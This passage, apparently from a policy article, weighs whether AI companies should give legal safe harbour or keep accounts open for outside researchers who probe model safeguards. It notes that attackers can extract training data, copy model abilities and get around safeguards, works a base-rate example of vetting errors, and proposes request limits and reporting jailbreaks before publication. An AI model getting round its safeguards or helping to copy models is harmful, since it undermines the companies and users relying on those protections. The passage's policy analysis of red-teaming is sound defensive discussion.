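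The main objection is that attackers would use the same protection. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that people with ordinary access can work out some of a model's characteristics, extract training data, copy its abilities or get around its safeguards. In April 2026, a White House official said that the US had evidence of "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns to copy American models, according to Transformer. People running such a campaign could easily claim to be researchers.

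The objection is weak against a legal safe harbour. An attacker using a false name is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit, so the threat of one mainly deters honest researchers, who publish under their own names. The objection is stronger against a promise to keep accounts open, because closing accounts slows attackers down.

Vetting researchers for protection has the same base-rate problem as any other detection method. Suppose 1,000 accounts try to break a model's safeguards, 20 belonging to genuine researchers and the rest to attackers. All 1,000 apply for protection, and a review panel approves 90% of the researchers and mistakenly approves 1% of the attackers. The panel would protect 18 researchers and about ten attackers, so more than a third of the protected accounts would belong to attackers.

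A company could reduce the harm by limiting how many requests a protected account can send and withdrawing protection from anyone who breaks the conditions. A few thousand requests would be enough to estimate how often a safeguard fails, but far too few to copy a leading model. They could still be enough to find a jailbreak, so researchers would also have to report their findings before publishing them.
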